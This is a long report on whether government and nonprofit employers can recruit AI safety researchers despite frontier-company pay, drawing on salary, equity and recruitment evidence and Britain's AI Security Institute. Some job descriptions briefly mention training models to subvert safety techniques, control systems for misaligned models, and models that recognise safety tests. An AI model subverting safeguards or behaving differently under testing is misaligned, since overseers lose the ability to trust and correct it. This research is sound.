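# Whether public-interest missions can draw AI safety researchers away from industry pay

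## The pay gap between AI companies and public employers

AI safety research is technical work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Many safety researchers work at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Governments and nonprofits want to hire the same people but offer less money. Some researchers accept the lower pay. Most of the evidence concerns those who accepted, so it is hard to establish how many others would, or how much the mission influences the decision.

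Public-interest employers vary widely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and hires under a pay ceiling. Its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed again, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Nonprofits that do alignment research, the part of the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, usually pay less than the companies. The US Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. A safety programme at one of these laboratories would have to compete with all of these employers for staff while offering a laboratory salary.

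The job is mostly experimental machine learning. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a job listing from June 2026, describes training models to report honestly, after answering, where their answer fell short. A sample project in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train language models to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well they do it. The duties in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) include interpretability research, which examines what a model is computing internally, and building control systems as a second line of defence in case a model turns out to be misaligned.

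Much of AI safety research applies ordinary model-building skills to safety problems. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to applicants with no safety background. So a public employer is competing with the wider market for people who can train and debug large models, not just with a handful of safety teams.

### Advertised salaries

The companies publish salary ranges in their job listings. OpenAI offered an alignment researcher $295,000 to $500,000 in the November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*. Anthropic's range for alignment work reaches the same top from a higher floor, and Anthropic has gone up to $560,000 for interpretability. Google DeepMind advertises much lower base pay and adds a target bonus, which is 15% of salary for the research engineer and 25% for the more senior post in Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist,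 Gemini Safety Post-Training*. (Both Google ranges come from copies on job boards.)

These ranges can change within months. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a safety post on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build more capable successors, at $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. By October, OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, apparently the same post, listed $380,000 to $500,000. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for its alignment science role in January and $350,000 to $500,000 by March. Part of that increase may reflect a wider pay band and not a raise, since the new range could also cover more senior people. Still, a public employer that based its pay scale on company listings in January would have been using outdated figures by March.

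| Employer | Role | Date in 2026 | Base salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | November | $295,000–$500,000 | Equity, bonus for eligible staff |
| OpenAI | Recursive self-improvement safety | October | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity, bonus for eligible staff |
| OpenAI | Agent safety | September | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI | Alignment science | June | $250,000–$445,000 | Equity, bonus for eligible staff |
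| Anthropic | Alignment science | March | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | January | $315,000–$560,000 | Equity, possibly incentive pay |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, safety and alignment | August | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, equity |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, safety training | Mid-year | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus, equity |

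### Equity, vesting and share sales

The pay in the right-hand column can be worth more than the salary. Total compensation means salary plus bonus plus the yearly value of shares or share-like awards, but job listings don't give the value of these awards. The two main forms are stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains only if the share becomes worth more than that price. An RSU is a promise of the share itself.

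Employees earn their equity gradually, through vesting. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, with a second condition that depended on the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. For example, a new hire whose $1.6 million in RSUs vests evenly over four years would earn $400,000 of it each year. If they quit after one year, they would keep $400,000 and forfeit $1.2 million. Unvested equity, the shares an employee would lose by leaving before a set date, therefore gives people a much stronger reason to stay than a salary does.

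OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 staff, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated by Fortune (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the total at 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. NDTV Profit, citing Anthropic's share-offering documents, reports $23.7 billion in restricted stock unit (RSU) costs for work that staff have yet to do. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so this averages around $4.5 million per employee.

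Neither average describes a typical safety researcher, because both cover all staff and a few very large awards pull an average well above the median. The Anthropic figure also spans several years of vesting and includes some recipients who are not employees. Still, the averages show that an equity award of a few hundred thousand dollars a year is a cautious assumption for a technical hire at either company. There is no comparable figure for Google DeepMind, which warns applicants that share grants are discretionary and not guaranteed.

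Newspaper reports of employees with fortunes of $100 million or more, and the exceptional payments some companies make to selected people, are a poor guide to what a public employer has to beat in an ordinary hire. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* cites one model-based estimate that 598 non-founder employees would hold at least $100 million after the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. Another estimate is that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity. Reuters could not verify either number. The largest holdings belong mainly to people who joined early. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, compared with the IPO price of $83. Nobody joining today can expect that multiple from a company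 already worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI gave one-time August bonuses to certain researchers and engineers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, a machine-written digest that deserves only limited trust.

Before Anthropic's IPO, its employees' shares were hard to sell, which was a reason to discount their value. Employees had to wait for a tender offer, in which a buyer purchases shares from staff at a set price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the company completed one in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, worth about $4.66 billion in total. The IPO made selling easier, but limits remain. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results early in 2027. After that,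 most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The staged limits also cover certain former employees, so in this respect quitting makes little difference to shares that have already vested.

### The choice as an inequality

Put all of this together and the decision has a simple form. A person takes the public job if

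*T* × (*P* + *V*) − *F* ≥ *T* × (*S* + *E* + *C*)

Here *T* is the number of years the person expects to stay, *P* is the yearly public salary, and *V* is the money value they place on a year of the public job's mission and conditions. On the company's side, *S* is salary, *E* is the yearly value of new equity and *C* is the value they place on the company's own mission and conditions. *F* is the unvested equity they forfeit by leaving a job they already hold. Rearranging gives a more useful version:

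*V* − *C* ≥ (*S* + *E* − *P*) + *F* ÷ *T*

The left side is how much better the public job is apart from money. A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up, or demands, because of a job's other qualities. *V* − *C* is the largest one this person would accept. The right side is what the move costs per year.

*C* matters because company safety teams also recruit on mission. Google DeepMind lists the impact of the work as the first reason to join its safety team, ahead of leadership support and strong colleagues, and argues that access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power allows research that would be hard to do elsewhere. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Many researchers believe they do the most good inside a company.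 For them, *V* − *C* may be close to zero or negative, however public-spirited they are, and a general appeal to public spirit will not persuade them. The public employer has to offer something the company cannot, such as independence from the firms whose models it tests.

A researcher choosing between two new jobs might be offered $195,000 by a public employer and a salary of $370,000 by a company, plus equity that we assume to be worth $400,000 a year. The gap is $575,000 a year, or $1.15 million over a two-year stay, before tax. Most of that gap is the assumed equity. If the equity were worth $1.5 million a year, OpenAI's reported average, the yearly gap would be $1.675 million. If the company job instead paid the bottom of Google DeepMind's research engineer range, with the target bonus and no equity, the gap would be about $5,000.

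A new graduate has nothing to forfeit, so *F* is zero, and the gap depends on which company job they could get. A graduate with no company offer gives up no company pay. If the public job pays $120,000, a graduate who turns down a full offer at the bottom of OpenAI's June alignment science range, $250,000 plus an assumed $200,000 a year in equity, gives up $330,000 a year. If their best alternative is a trainee post like Anthropic's safety fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week according to IBTimes UK, the gap is roughly $80,000 on a full-year basis.

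Researchers can also join a company later, with experience, but if its share price rises while they wait, a grant of the same dollar value will contain fewer shares. At Anthropic's IPO price, a grant contained less than a third as many shares as one of equal value would have at the April tender price. The head of a private-share marketplace told Reuters, in a story carried by VCCircle, that an early junior hire at Anthropic should end up better off than a very senior one who joined just before the IPO. A graduate deciding now could gain or lose by waiting, since a listed company's shares can also fall.

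For someone already inside a company, *F* can be much larger than the other costs. Imagine a researcher on the same $370,000 salary with $2.4 million in RSUs that vest evenly over the next three years, and ignore any new awards. Two years in the public job would cost this researcher $350,000 in salary and the $1.6 million in shares that would have vested during that time, or the full $2.4 million if the researcher would otherwise have stayed all three years. The total is $1.95 million to $2.75 million, compared with $1.15 million for the outside candidate. A short tour of duty, a stay of a few years in public service that both sides expect to end, limits the total salary a person gives up but raises *F*/*T*, because the lost shares are spread over fewer years. Such a person is cheapest to recruit just after a large block of shares has vested.

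The same pay cut matters less to a wealthier person. A common model assumes that satisfaction from money grows with its logarithm, so that equal percentage losses hurt equally. Under that assumption, losing $1.15 million hurts someone with $5 million in savings and expected future earnings about 4.4 times as much as someone with $20 million. The wealthier person therefore needs a much weaker attachment to the mission to make the same move. The Anthropic IPO has probably enlarged this wealthier group. Its option holders had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September 2026, of which about $73 billion had already vested. Some of them could now take a government salary and hardly notice the loss, at least once they can sell.

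### Reading a successful hire

When a public employer hires a researcher who could apparently have earned three or four times as much, the mission did not necessarily outweigh the pay. The inequality allows at least three other explanations. The researcher may never have had a company offer, in which case *S* and *E* were imaginary and they gave up much less. They may already have been rich, so the money mattered little to them. Or they may have wanted to leave their company anyway, because they had quarrelled over its direction or were exhausted, which makes *C* low or even negative. Someone in that third position might have gone to a university or taken a year off if the public job had not existed. The choice is good evidence of the mission's pull only if the researcher held a live company offer, needed the money and had no grievance. Even then, accepting a gap of $575,000 shows only that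 *V* − *C* was at least that large for that one person.

Interviews with researchers who chose public employers can mislead because of a selection effect: those researchers differ from the ones who weren't interviewed. Suppose that forty researchers hold offers from both a company and a public institute, and three choose the institute. Those three will give honest and moving accounts of public purpose, but we would learn nothing from them about the thirty-seven who declined, or about the larger number who saw the salary and did not apply. Their accounts would also be the same whether the institute had only three posts to fill, which would make its recruitment a complete success, or needed thirty people, which would make it a failure.

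Refusals are also hard to interpret. A candidate may turn down a public job because hiring took eight months or because the job required moving to another city, and these obstacles cost less to fix than a pay gap of half a million dollars. To tell these explanations apart, an employer would need to record every offer it makes, each candidate's best alternative, who declined and why, and how long those who accepted stayed.

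## Experiments on whether people accept less pay for a mission

People who take mission-driven jobs may differ from those who don't, and economists have two main ways to deal with this. They can compare several job offers made to the same person, or they can randomise what a job advertisement promises, so that any systematic difference in who applies comes from the advertisement. None of the studies below looked at AI researchers, and several measure a narrower motive than a wish to serve the public, such as wanting the freedom to publish.

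### What workers give up

The best-known estimate for scientists comes from *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), which uses competing job offers. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. His main sample has 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had at least two. For each offer he recorded the base salary and how "scientific" the job was, judged by whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue existing projects.

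Simply comparing salaries across jobs would be misleading here. For example, one hypothetical biologist has an offer of $100,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and $83,000 from one that allows it. A second, more able biologist has offers of $130,000 and $108,000 on the same terms. If the first takes the job that forbids publishing and the second takes the one that allows it, an outsider who sees only the jobs they took will find that the job allowing publishing pays $8,000 more, even though both biologists were offered about 17% less for the right to publish.

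Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives the wage equation behind Stern's method. In simplified notation it is

*w* = *a* × [*b* + (*r* − *p*) × *SCI*]

Here *w* is the wage offer, *a* is the scientist's ability, *b* is what each unit of ability earns in an ordinary job, and *SCI* is 1 for a science-oriented job and 0 otherwise. A science-oriented job may lower pay because scientists like it and accept less, which is *p*. It may also raise pay by making them more productive, and *r* is the share of that gain they can bargain for. Dividing a scientist's science-oriented offer by the same scientist's ordinary offer cancels *a*, which Stern could not observe, and leaves 1 + (*r* − *p*) ÷ *b*.

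Without this correction, science-oriented jobs appeared to pay slightly more, though the difference was statistically insignificant. With it, they appeared to pay less. One main estimate was −0.19 in the logarithm of salary. Williams rounds this to a 20% discount, but it works out to about 17%. Stern also found a discount after excluding academic jobs. The discount is a net figure, *p* minus *r*, so the taste for science alone could be worth more than 17%.

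The sample is small and contains only people who applied for these jobs and got offers. A biologist who would never consider a firm that bans publishing has no offer from one to compare. Stern checked for some other selection problems and found that the offers people accepted looked much like the ones they refused, and that biologists with a single offer had similar kinds of jobs open to them as those with several.

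It is harder to tell why scientists accept less pay. Publications help a scientist get the next job, and as Williams points out, Stern's paper doesn't rule out that the biologists accepted less to advance their own careers. The motive matters to employers. Someone who accepts less because the work matters to them may keep doing so, whereas someone building a publication record may leave once it is good enough. Sauermann and Roach similarly note in *The Price of Silence* that scientists who accept lower pay so that they can publish and earn more later may eventually ask for a raise or go elsewhere.

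Sauermann and Roach also show that an average can hide large differences between people. They asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing rules. Someone who wants $90,000 from a firm that allows publishing and $100,000 from one that doesn't has a price of $10,000 for giving up publishing. In a survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) found that some would hardly give up publishing at any price, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay.

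The questions were hypothetical and respondents lost nothing by answering inaccurately, so the spread of answers is probably more reliable than any particular dollar figure. That spread matters a lot for recruitment. An employer with five posts can fill them from the few people who care most, but one with two hundred soon reaches people who care much less, so the average discount doesn't describe either situation well.

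The price was also higher among scientists who valued peer recognition or contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), an earlier study of PhD students, found that those who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources. So a public employer that recruits from company staff may find fewer of the people it wants. How many fewer is unclear for AI safety, where company teams also recruit on mission.

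Differences between people can also inflate the apparent cost of choosing academic science. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) puts the raw pay gap between academic and industrial scientists at 28%. The gap falls to 13% after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics, so more than half of the raw gap came from differences in who took which job.

The largest discount comes from a study outside science. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited people for short jobs on two online marketplaces, told a random subset about the employer's social responsibility, and then asked everyone what pay they would accept. According to her employer, Columbia Business School, the marketplaces were Elance, a platform for freelancers such as programmers and designers, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do quick tasks for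 very little money.

In Burbano's first experiment, the message lowered pay demands only marginally on average, but it had a significant effect on the best performers, who gave up the premium they would otherwise have asked for. In the second, workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same job. But a freelancer who lowers a bid risks a few hours at a poor rate, which is a different kind of decision from giving up years of company pay.

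Burbano argues that even purely self-interested workers prefer a responsible employer, because they expect a firm that treats the community well to treat its staff well. If she is right, workers accept part of the discount in exchange for the security and decent management they expect, rather than as a sacrifice. A public employer with a good mission but a reputation for chaotic management would not get that part of the discount.

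### What higher pay does to the applicant pool

This evidence suggests that some people will take less money for a job they value. But a lower salary also changes who applies, so an employer should not necessarily offer less. Mexico's federal government tested how pay affects who applies in 2011, when it hired 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports the results.

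The government advertised the same job in 106 places. It offered 5,000 pesos a month, about $500 at the time, in 65 places chosen at random and 3,750 in the other 41. Then 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and public service motivation. Researchers measured that motivation with a standard questionnaire on how far people agree with statements about things such as civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice.

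The higher wage attracted more able people. Their previous jobs had paid about 820 pesos a month more, and they scored about half a point higher on a 12-item reasoning test. Sites with the higher wage also drew about twice as many applicants who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos, above either wage on offer. (Most applicants had no job at the time, so this is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it sounds.)

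Applicants' public service motivation rose slightly with the higher wage, by 0.09 points on an index with a standard deviation of about 0.7, but this result looks less certain after allowing for the number of traits that Dal Bó and colleagues tested. The higher wage made no clear difference to reported volunteering, and the share of applicants who said they had done charity work in the past year was about 10 percentage points lower. The safest reading is that offering a third more pay attracted abler applicants without any obvious loss of public spirit.

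The higher wage also filled more posts. The government drew candidates at random from the eligible applicants, and 43% of those offered the lower wage accepted, compared with about 58% of those offered the higher one. The number of applicants per site also rose by 26%, though that could be due to chance. Multiplying the two effects gives about 70% more recruits for a 33% pay rise.

Across both wages, 13% of the people the government selected refused the job and another 32% never answered. Some may have found other work in the three to four weeks that had usually passed since the exam. Nearly all of the gain from higher pay came from people being easier to reach, while outright refusals barely changed. Counting only refusals would therefore wrongly suggest that pay hardly mattered.

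Distance from home also affected acceptance. Among the candidates whom the government reached, about 80% accepted a posting within 100 km of home at either wage. Beyond 200 km, acceptance fell to 25% at the lower wage but stayed at around 80% at the higher one, which was 1,250 pesos a month more.

The Mexican experiment has two large gaps for this report. Every applicant saw the same mission, so the results can't show how much pay people would give up for a mission. The experiment also measured who applied and who accepted, but not whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

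An experiment in Zambia helps with the second gap. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) worked with a national recruitment drive for a new health post, in which some adverts stressed career opportunities and others stressed service to the community. Benevit's summary in *How do career benefits affect the recruitment and productivity of civil service agents?* gives the sample as 1,585 adults.

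The career adverts attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the less talented. The more talented applicants drawn by the career message cared about others as much as other talented applicants did, and it was the talented applicants who were hired. Recruits from the career adverts visited more households and organised more community meetings than recruits from the service adverts, according to the American Economic Association, and more children in their areas had check-ups and vaccinations. Ashraf and colleagues report a 25% fall in child malnutrition.

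Outside options probably explain part of this pattern. Talented people can find careers elsewhere, so the career benefits are more likely to persuade those who also care about the work. People with poor alternatives might apply for the benefits alone. The good outcome therefore still depended on the employer's ability to identify talented applicants. Without it, the employer would have hired some of the less public-spirited people whom the career adverts attracted.

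### Low pay as a screen for commitment

Dal Bó and colleagues show that the case for using low salaries to select motivated workers depends on an assumption about how ability and motivation are related. Public employers and nonprofits sometimes make this case, and several economic models support it. These employers reason that anyone who accepts a low salary must care about the work, and that higher pay would let in people who are there for the money.

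In their model a person takes the public job if

*w* + *π* ≥ *v* + *ε*

where *w* is the public wage, *π* is the value the person puts on public service, *v* is what their ability earns elsewhere, and *ε* is luck in the job market. If *π* and *v* are unrelated, the filter works. Consider two researchers who could each earn $150,000 elsewhere and who value public service at $10,000 and $60,000 a year. A public salary of $100,000 attracts only the more committed one. At $145,000 both apply, and the average commitment of applicants falls.

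The result changes if the more committed researcher is also much more able, with an outside offer of $250,000, while the other could earn only $100,000. A public salary of $100,000 now attracts only the *less* committed researcher, and the employer has to pay $190,000 to attract both. This happens whenever outside pay rises faster than commitment from less to more committed people. It would produce what Dal Bó and colleagues found in Mexico, where higher pay attracted more able applicants with no visible loss of motivation.

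Scientists may fit the second case. In Sauermann and Roach's 2014 survey, those who rated their own ability highly and those from top institutions would give up more pay to be able to publish. But they still wanted more money than their peers, even from firms that let them publish. In Burbano's first experiment, by contrast, the best performers gave up their premium after the message about social responsibility. But that premium was for a short online job. A leading scientist's premium reflects years of better offers, and a message seems unlikely to remove it.

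So low pay screens for commitment only in a limited sense. Among people with identical outside offers, those who accept less probably do value the job more. But employers recruit from people with very different alternatives, and a low salary is easiest to accept for those who have no better offer.

This is especially a problem in AI safety, where a recruit may never have had a company offer to turn down. At lower public salaries, a larger share of applicants will probably have no such offer.

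A raise would do little to attract people who are mainly interested in money and can get a company job. With the $195,000 public salary and $770,000 company package from the earlier example, a raise to $250,000 would still leave a gap of $520,000, which is large enough to test anyone's commitment. The extra $55,000 could make the job possible for a committed person with a mortgage or children. The raise would also appeal to weaker candidates with no company offer, so the employer would need a good technical assessment to screen them out.

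Low pay might still be worth keeping if commitment were very hard to assess and an uncommitted hire could do serious damage, for example by using confidential access to one company's models to win a job at another. Even then, interviews, references and rules about later employment deal with that risk more directly than a low salary does.

### How far the results carry to AI safety

The pay differences in these studies were far smaller than in AI. The lower Mexican wage was 25% below the higher one, and Stern's biologists accepted about 17% less. In the example above, the public salary is about 75% below the company package. On a logarithmic scale, a 75% cut is about seven times as large as a 17% cut. Even the 44% cut in Burbano's study would bring a $770,000 package down only to about $430,000, well above what the public job pays.

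Percentages may exaggerate how hard it is for well-paid researchers to accept less money. A Mexican applicant who gave up a quarter of $500 a month may have struggled with basic expenses. A researcher on $195,000 can live comfortably in most places, and would mostly be giving up savings, a bigger house or early retirement. If the value of extra money falls faster than the logarithm implies, well-paid researchers might accept much larger percentage cuts than anyone in these studies did. This is plausible, particularly for people who already have savings, but none of the experiments tested it, so treating their estimates as a forecast in either direction would be a mistake.

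These experiments are also hard to apply to AI safety researchers because the companies have missions of their own. Burbano compared workers who heard about an employer's social responsibility with workers who heard nothing about it. Safety researchers usually compare two employers that both claim to reduce the risks of AI, and a company may let them publish as well. Neither Burbano's discount nor Stern's therefore measures what a public employer could save on pay.

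The Zambian result applies more easily to AI safety hiring, though it is only suggestive. Career prospects there attracted talented people without deterring public-spirited ones, and a public employer that can't raise pay can often improve career prospects. It could let researchers publish under their own names, give them early responsibility or help them find their next job. People drawn by career prospects may later leave for better ones, so this approach suits fixed-term posts better than permanent ones.

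No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomised pay or mission in real job offers to AI researchers. A public employer could run one by advertising the same post at two salaries, or with two descriptions of the work, but the small number of offers would be a serious obstacle. In an experiment with 350 first-round offers from the Mexican government, higher pay raised acceptance by an estimated 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.4 points. With 40 offers, the standard error would be roughly 16 points, too large to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Several institutes would have to pool their offers over several years to match the precision of the Mexican estimate.

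## How Britain's AI Security Institute hired researchers, and who left

There are no experiments on AI safety researchers, so the best available evidence is what happened when governments tried to hire them. Britain started early and has gone furthest. By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, and none except its senior leaders could earn more than £145,000 (about $195,000). It recruited them by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service pay and getting permission to hire without open competition. Much less is public about the people who refused its offers or later left.

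### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first 11 weeks it signed up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, and recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge, according to its progress reports. A professor gives up little by joining an advisory board, so these early names are weak evidence about whether researchers will accept lower pay. That autumn the taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team, and Rumman Chowdhury from Humane Intelligence, according to Computer Weekly.

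Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Another 23 researchers started between October and February. By May 2024 the technical team had passed 30, and AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there.

Published figures for AISI's current size differ. The New York Times reported in May 2026, in an article republished by The Indian Express, that it had roughly 100 employees. A month later, AISI said in its *Director AISI* job advert that it had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The newspaper's figure therefore probably covers only the researchers and engineers. The others work in areas such as policy, operations and national security.

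Another figure, around 250, comes from AISI's March 2026 advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. AISI probably didn't lose fifty people in three months. The larger figure may include contractors, people on loan from other employers or unfilled posts, but AISI didn't define "staff" in either advert. The figure of just over 100 is the better measure of how many researchers accept public pay.

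AISI used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had scrapped by August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

### A civil service salary with an allowance on top

Civil service salaries depend on grade, and a researcher's grade pays far less than the AI job market. The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes up some of the difference with a "technical talent allowance". In 2025 it advertised for a research lead at up to £145,000, with a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The allowance more than doubles the researcher's pay without moving them into a senior management grade. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the allowance is paid together with the salary and staff can spend it however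 they like.

The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists five pay levels. The lowest, Level 3, pays £65,000 to £75,000, and only the highest pays £145,000. In June 2026 AISI was hiring for a team that studies whether safety tests still work on models that can recognise them. According to the advert, it expected to recruit at Level 4, which pays £85,000 to £95,000 (roughly $114,000 to $128,000), or possibly at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. The $195,000 public salary in the earlier examples is therefore the top of AISI's scale, and a recruit to that team would get closer to the $120,000 in the graduate example.

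In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* advert still had that range in April 2026, but by September 2026 its *Misuse Red Team* advert offered £65,000 to £145,000. The newer range is wider because it covers one more level at each end. Level 4 still starts at £85,000 and Level 6 still stops at £135,000.

| Advert | Advertised range | Base salary at the top of the range | Allowance at the top of the range |
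|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | £85,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £66,230 |
| 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 |
| June 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 |
| September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Between the 2025 advert and the one from September 2026, the top base salary rose by £5,835, or about 8.5%, but the allowance fell by the same amount, so total pay stayed at £145,000. A new recruit at that level gains only through the pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance, so the higher base adds about £1,700 a year in contributions. Meanwhile, inflation has reduced the value of that total, and company pay has gone up.

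AISI could probably afford to pay more. It has £66 million a year, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026. Giving each of 100 technical staff another £100,000 a year would cost £10 million before employment taxes, or about 15% of the annual budget. Public pay rules seem more likely to be the limit. AISI advertised its own director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a top-level researcher can already earn more than a director at the bottom of that range. A much higher ceiling for researchers would be awkward to defend to the rest of the civil service.

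Even doubling the ceiling to £290,000 (about $390,000) would roughly match only the salary in the earlier example of a company offer, not the equity. But it would make a large difference to people comparing AISI with a nonprofit, a university, or a company job that has little equity.

### Hiring without open competition

The civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission (2024), which regulates civil service recruitment, departments run competitions themselves for jobs below director level, while an independent commissioner chairs those for more senior jobs. The law lets the Commission make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

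AISI used exceptions to fair and open recruitment early on. Its May 2024 advert offered a contract of 12 to 24 months, labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)". That year it also asked the Civil Service Commission for help, because the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI argued that it had to build a team quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

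The result was a pilot of Class Approvals. Normally a department needs the Commission's permission for each exception at director level or above. Under a Class Approval, the Commission approves the kind of job and the selection method in advance, and the department can then appoint anyone who meets those conditions. For example, AISI might get permission to hire ten research engineers before it has found any of them. It could then make each offer without writing to the Commission again.

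The conditions for AISI included holding technical and behavioural interviews and reporting its appointments. The Commission was satisfied with how the arrangement worked. It raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

The only detailed count covers April to September 2025. For that period, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointees, six of whom AISI reported in late October. All 15 had temporary appointments approved for 24 months. AISI was the only organisation on the list to use this route for temporary appointments. The other 18 people were on secondment, most of them lawyers on short stays at the competition regulator.

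Fifteen is a minimum because the list covers only people whose grade or salary is at director level. It includes research engineers and a software engineer because salary alone can qualify someone. AISI's director range begins at £100,000, so the cut-off is probably near there, which would include most people at Level 5 and above and no one at Levels 3 and 4. DSIT's *Response* to an information request confirms that many of the department's other exceptions were also short-term technical staff at AISI, but does not give a total for them.

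It isn't clear how fast AISI's hiring became. Candidates were used to hiring that took a week, but the Commission gives no figure for AISI itself. In September 2026 AISI told applicants to expect some or all of six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. Successful candidates then need a criminal record check and basic security clearance before AISI can appoint them. These steps would be hard to complete in a week, though the process may still be much quicker than an ordinary civil service competition.

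Without open competition, managers may simply hire people they already know, which is a real risk in a small field where many researchers have worked together. The required interviews reduce that risk and help AISI pick out talented applicants, which mattered in the Zambian experiment.

### Who came, and what they gave up

Geoffrey Irving is the clearest example of a researcher who left a company for AISI. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. According to his *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he left DeepMind in December 2023, started at AISI the following April as a research director, and later became chief scientist.

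Irving joined because he thought that technical safety research was moving too slowly, that coordination between AI developers and the rest of society needed more resources, and that governments had a large role in it. He expected to spend his time advising on policy from inside government, a job no company could have offered him. He also expected to do less safety research than at DeepMind, because he believed at the time that companies were the better place for most of it.

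Irving could probably have kept his job at DeepMind, and he describes no quarrel with the company. We don't know whether he needed the money. His pay at AISI doesn't appear to be public, and the £145,000 ceiling doesn't apply to senior leaders. He recalls that people often asked him about the move because they were considering a similar one, which suggests some interest among his peers but doesn't show how many followed him.

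Leung's case is less useful for estimating what a machine learning researcher would give up. She worked on governance at OpenAI, and a government job offers governance specialists much more of the work they want to do than it offers most engineers. She became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024 and the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, splitting her time between the two jobs, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

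Ian Hogarth, an investor who helped to found AISI and is its chair, had put money into Anthropic early on. Once he was at AISI he sold those shares, because they would have given him a financial interest in a company it tests. He told the New York Times that the choice was "expensive" and that, with a mortgage, it had not been trivial. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion looked possible. A $10,000 stake that grew in proportion would have become $2.25 million, although the real gain would be smaller because the company issued new shares.

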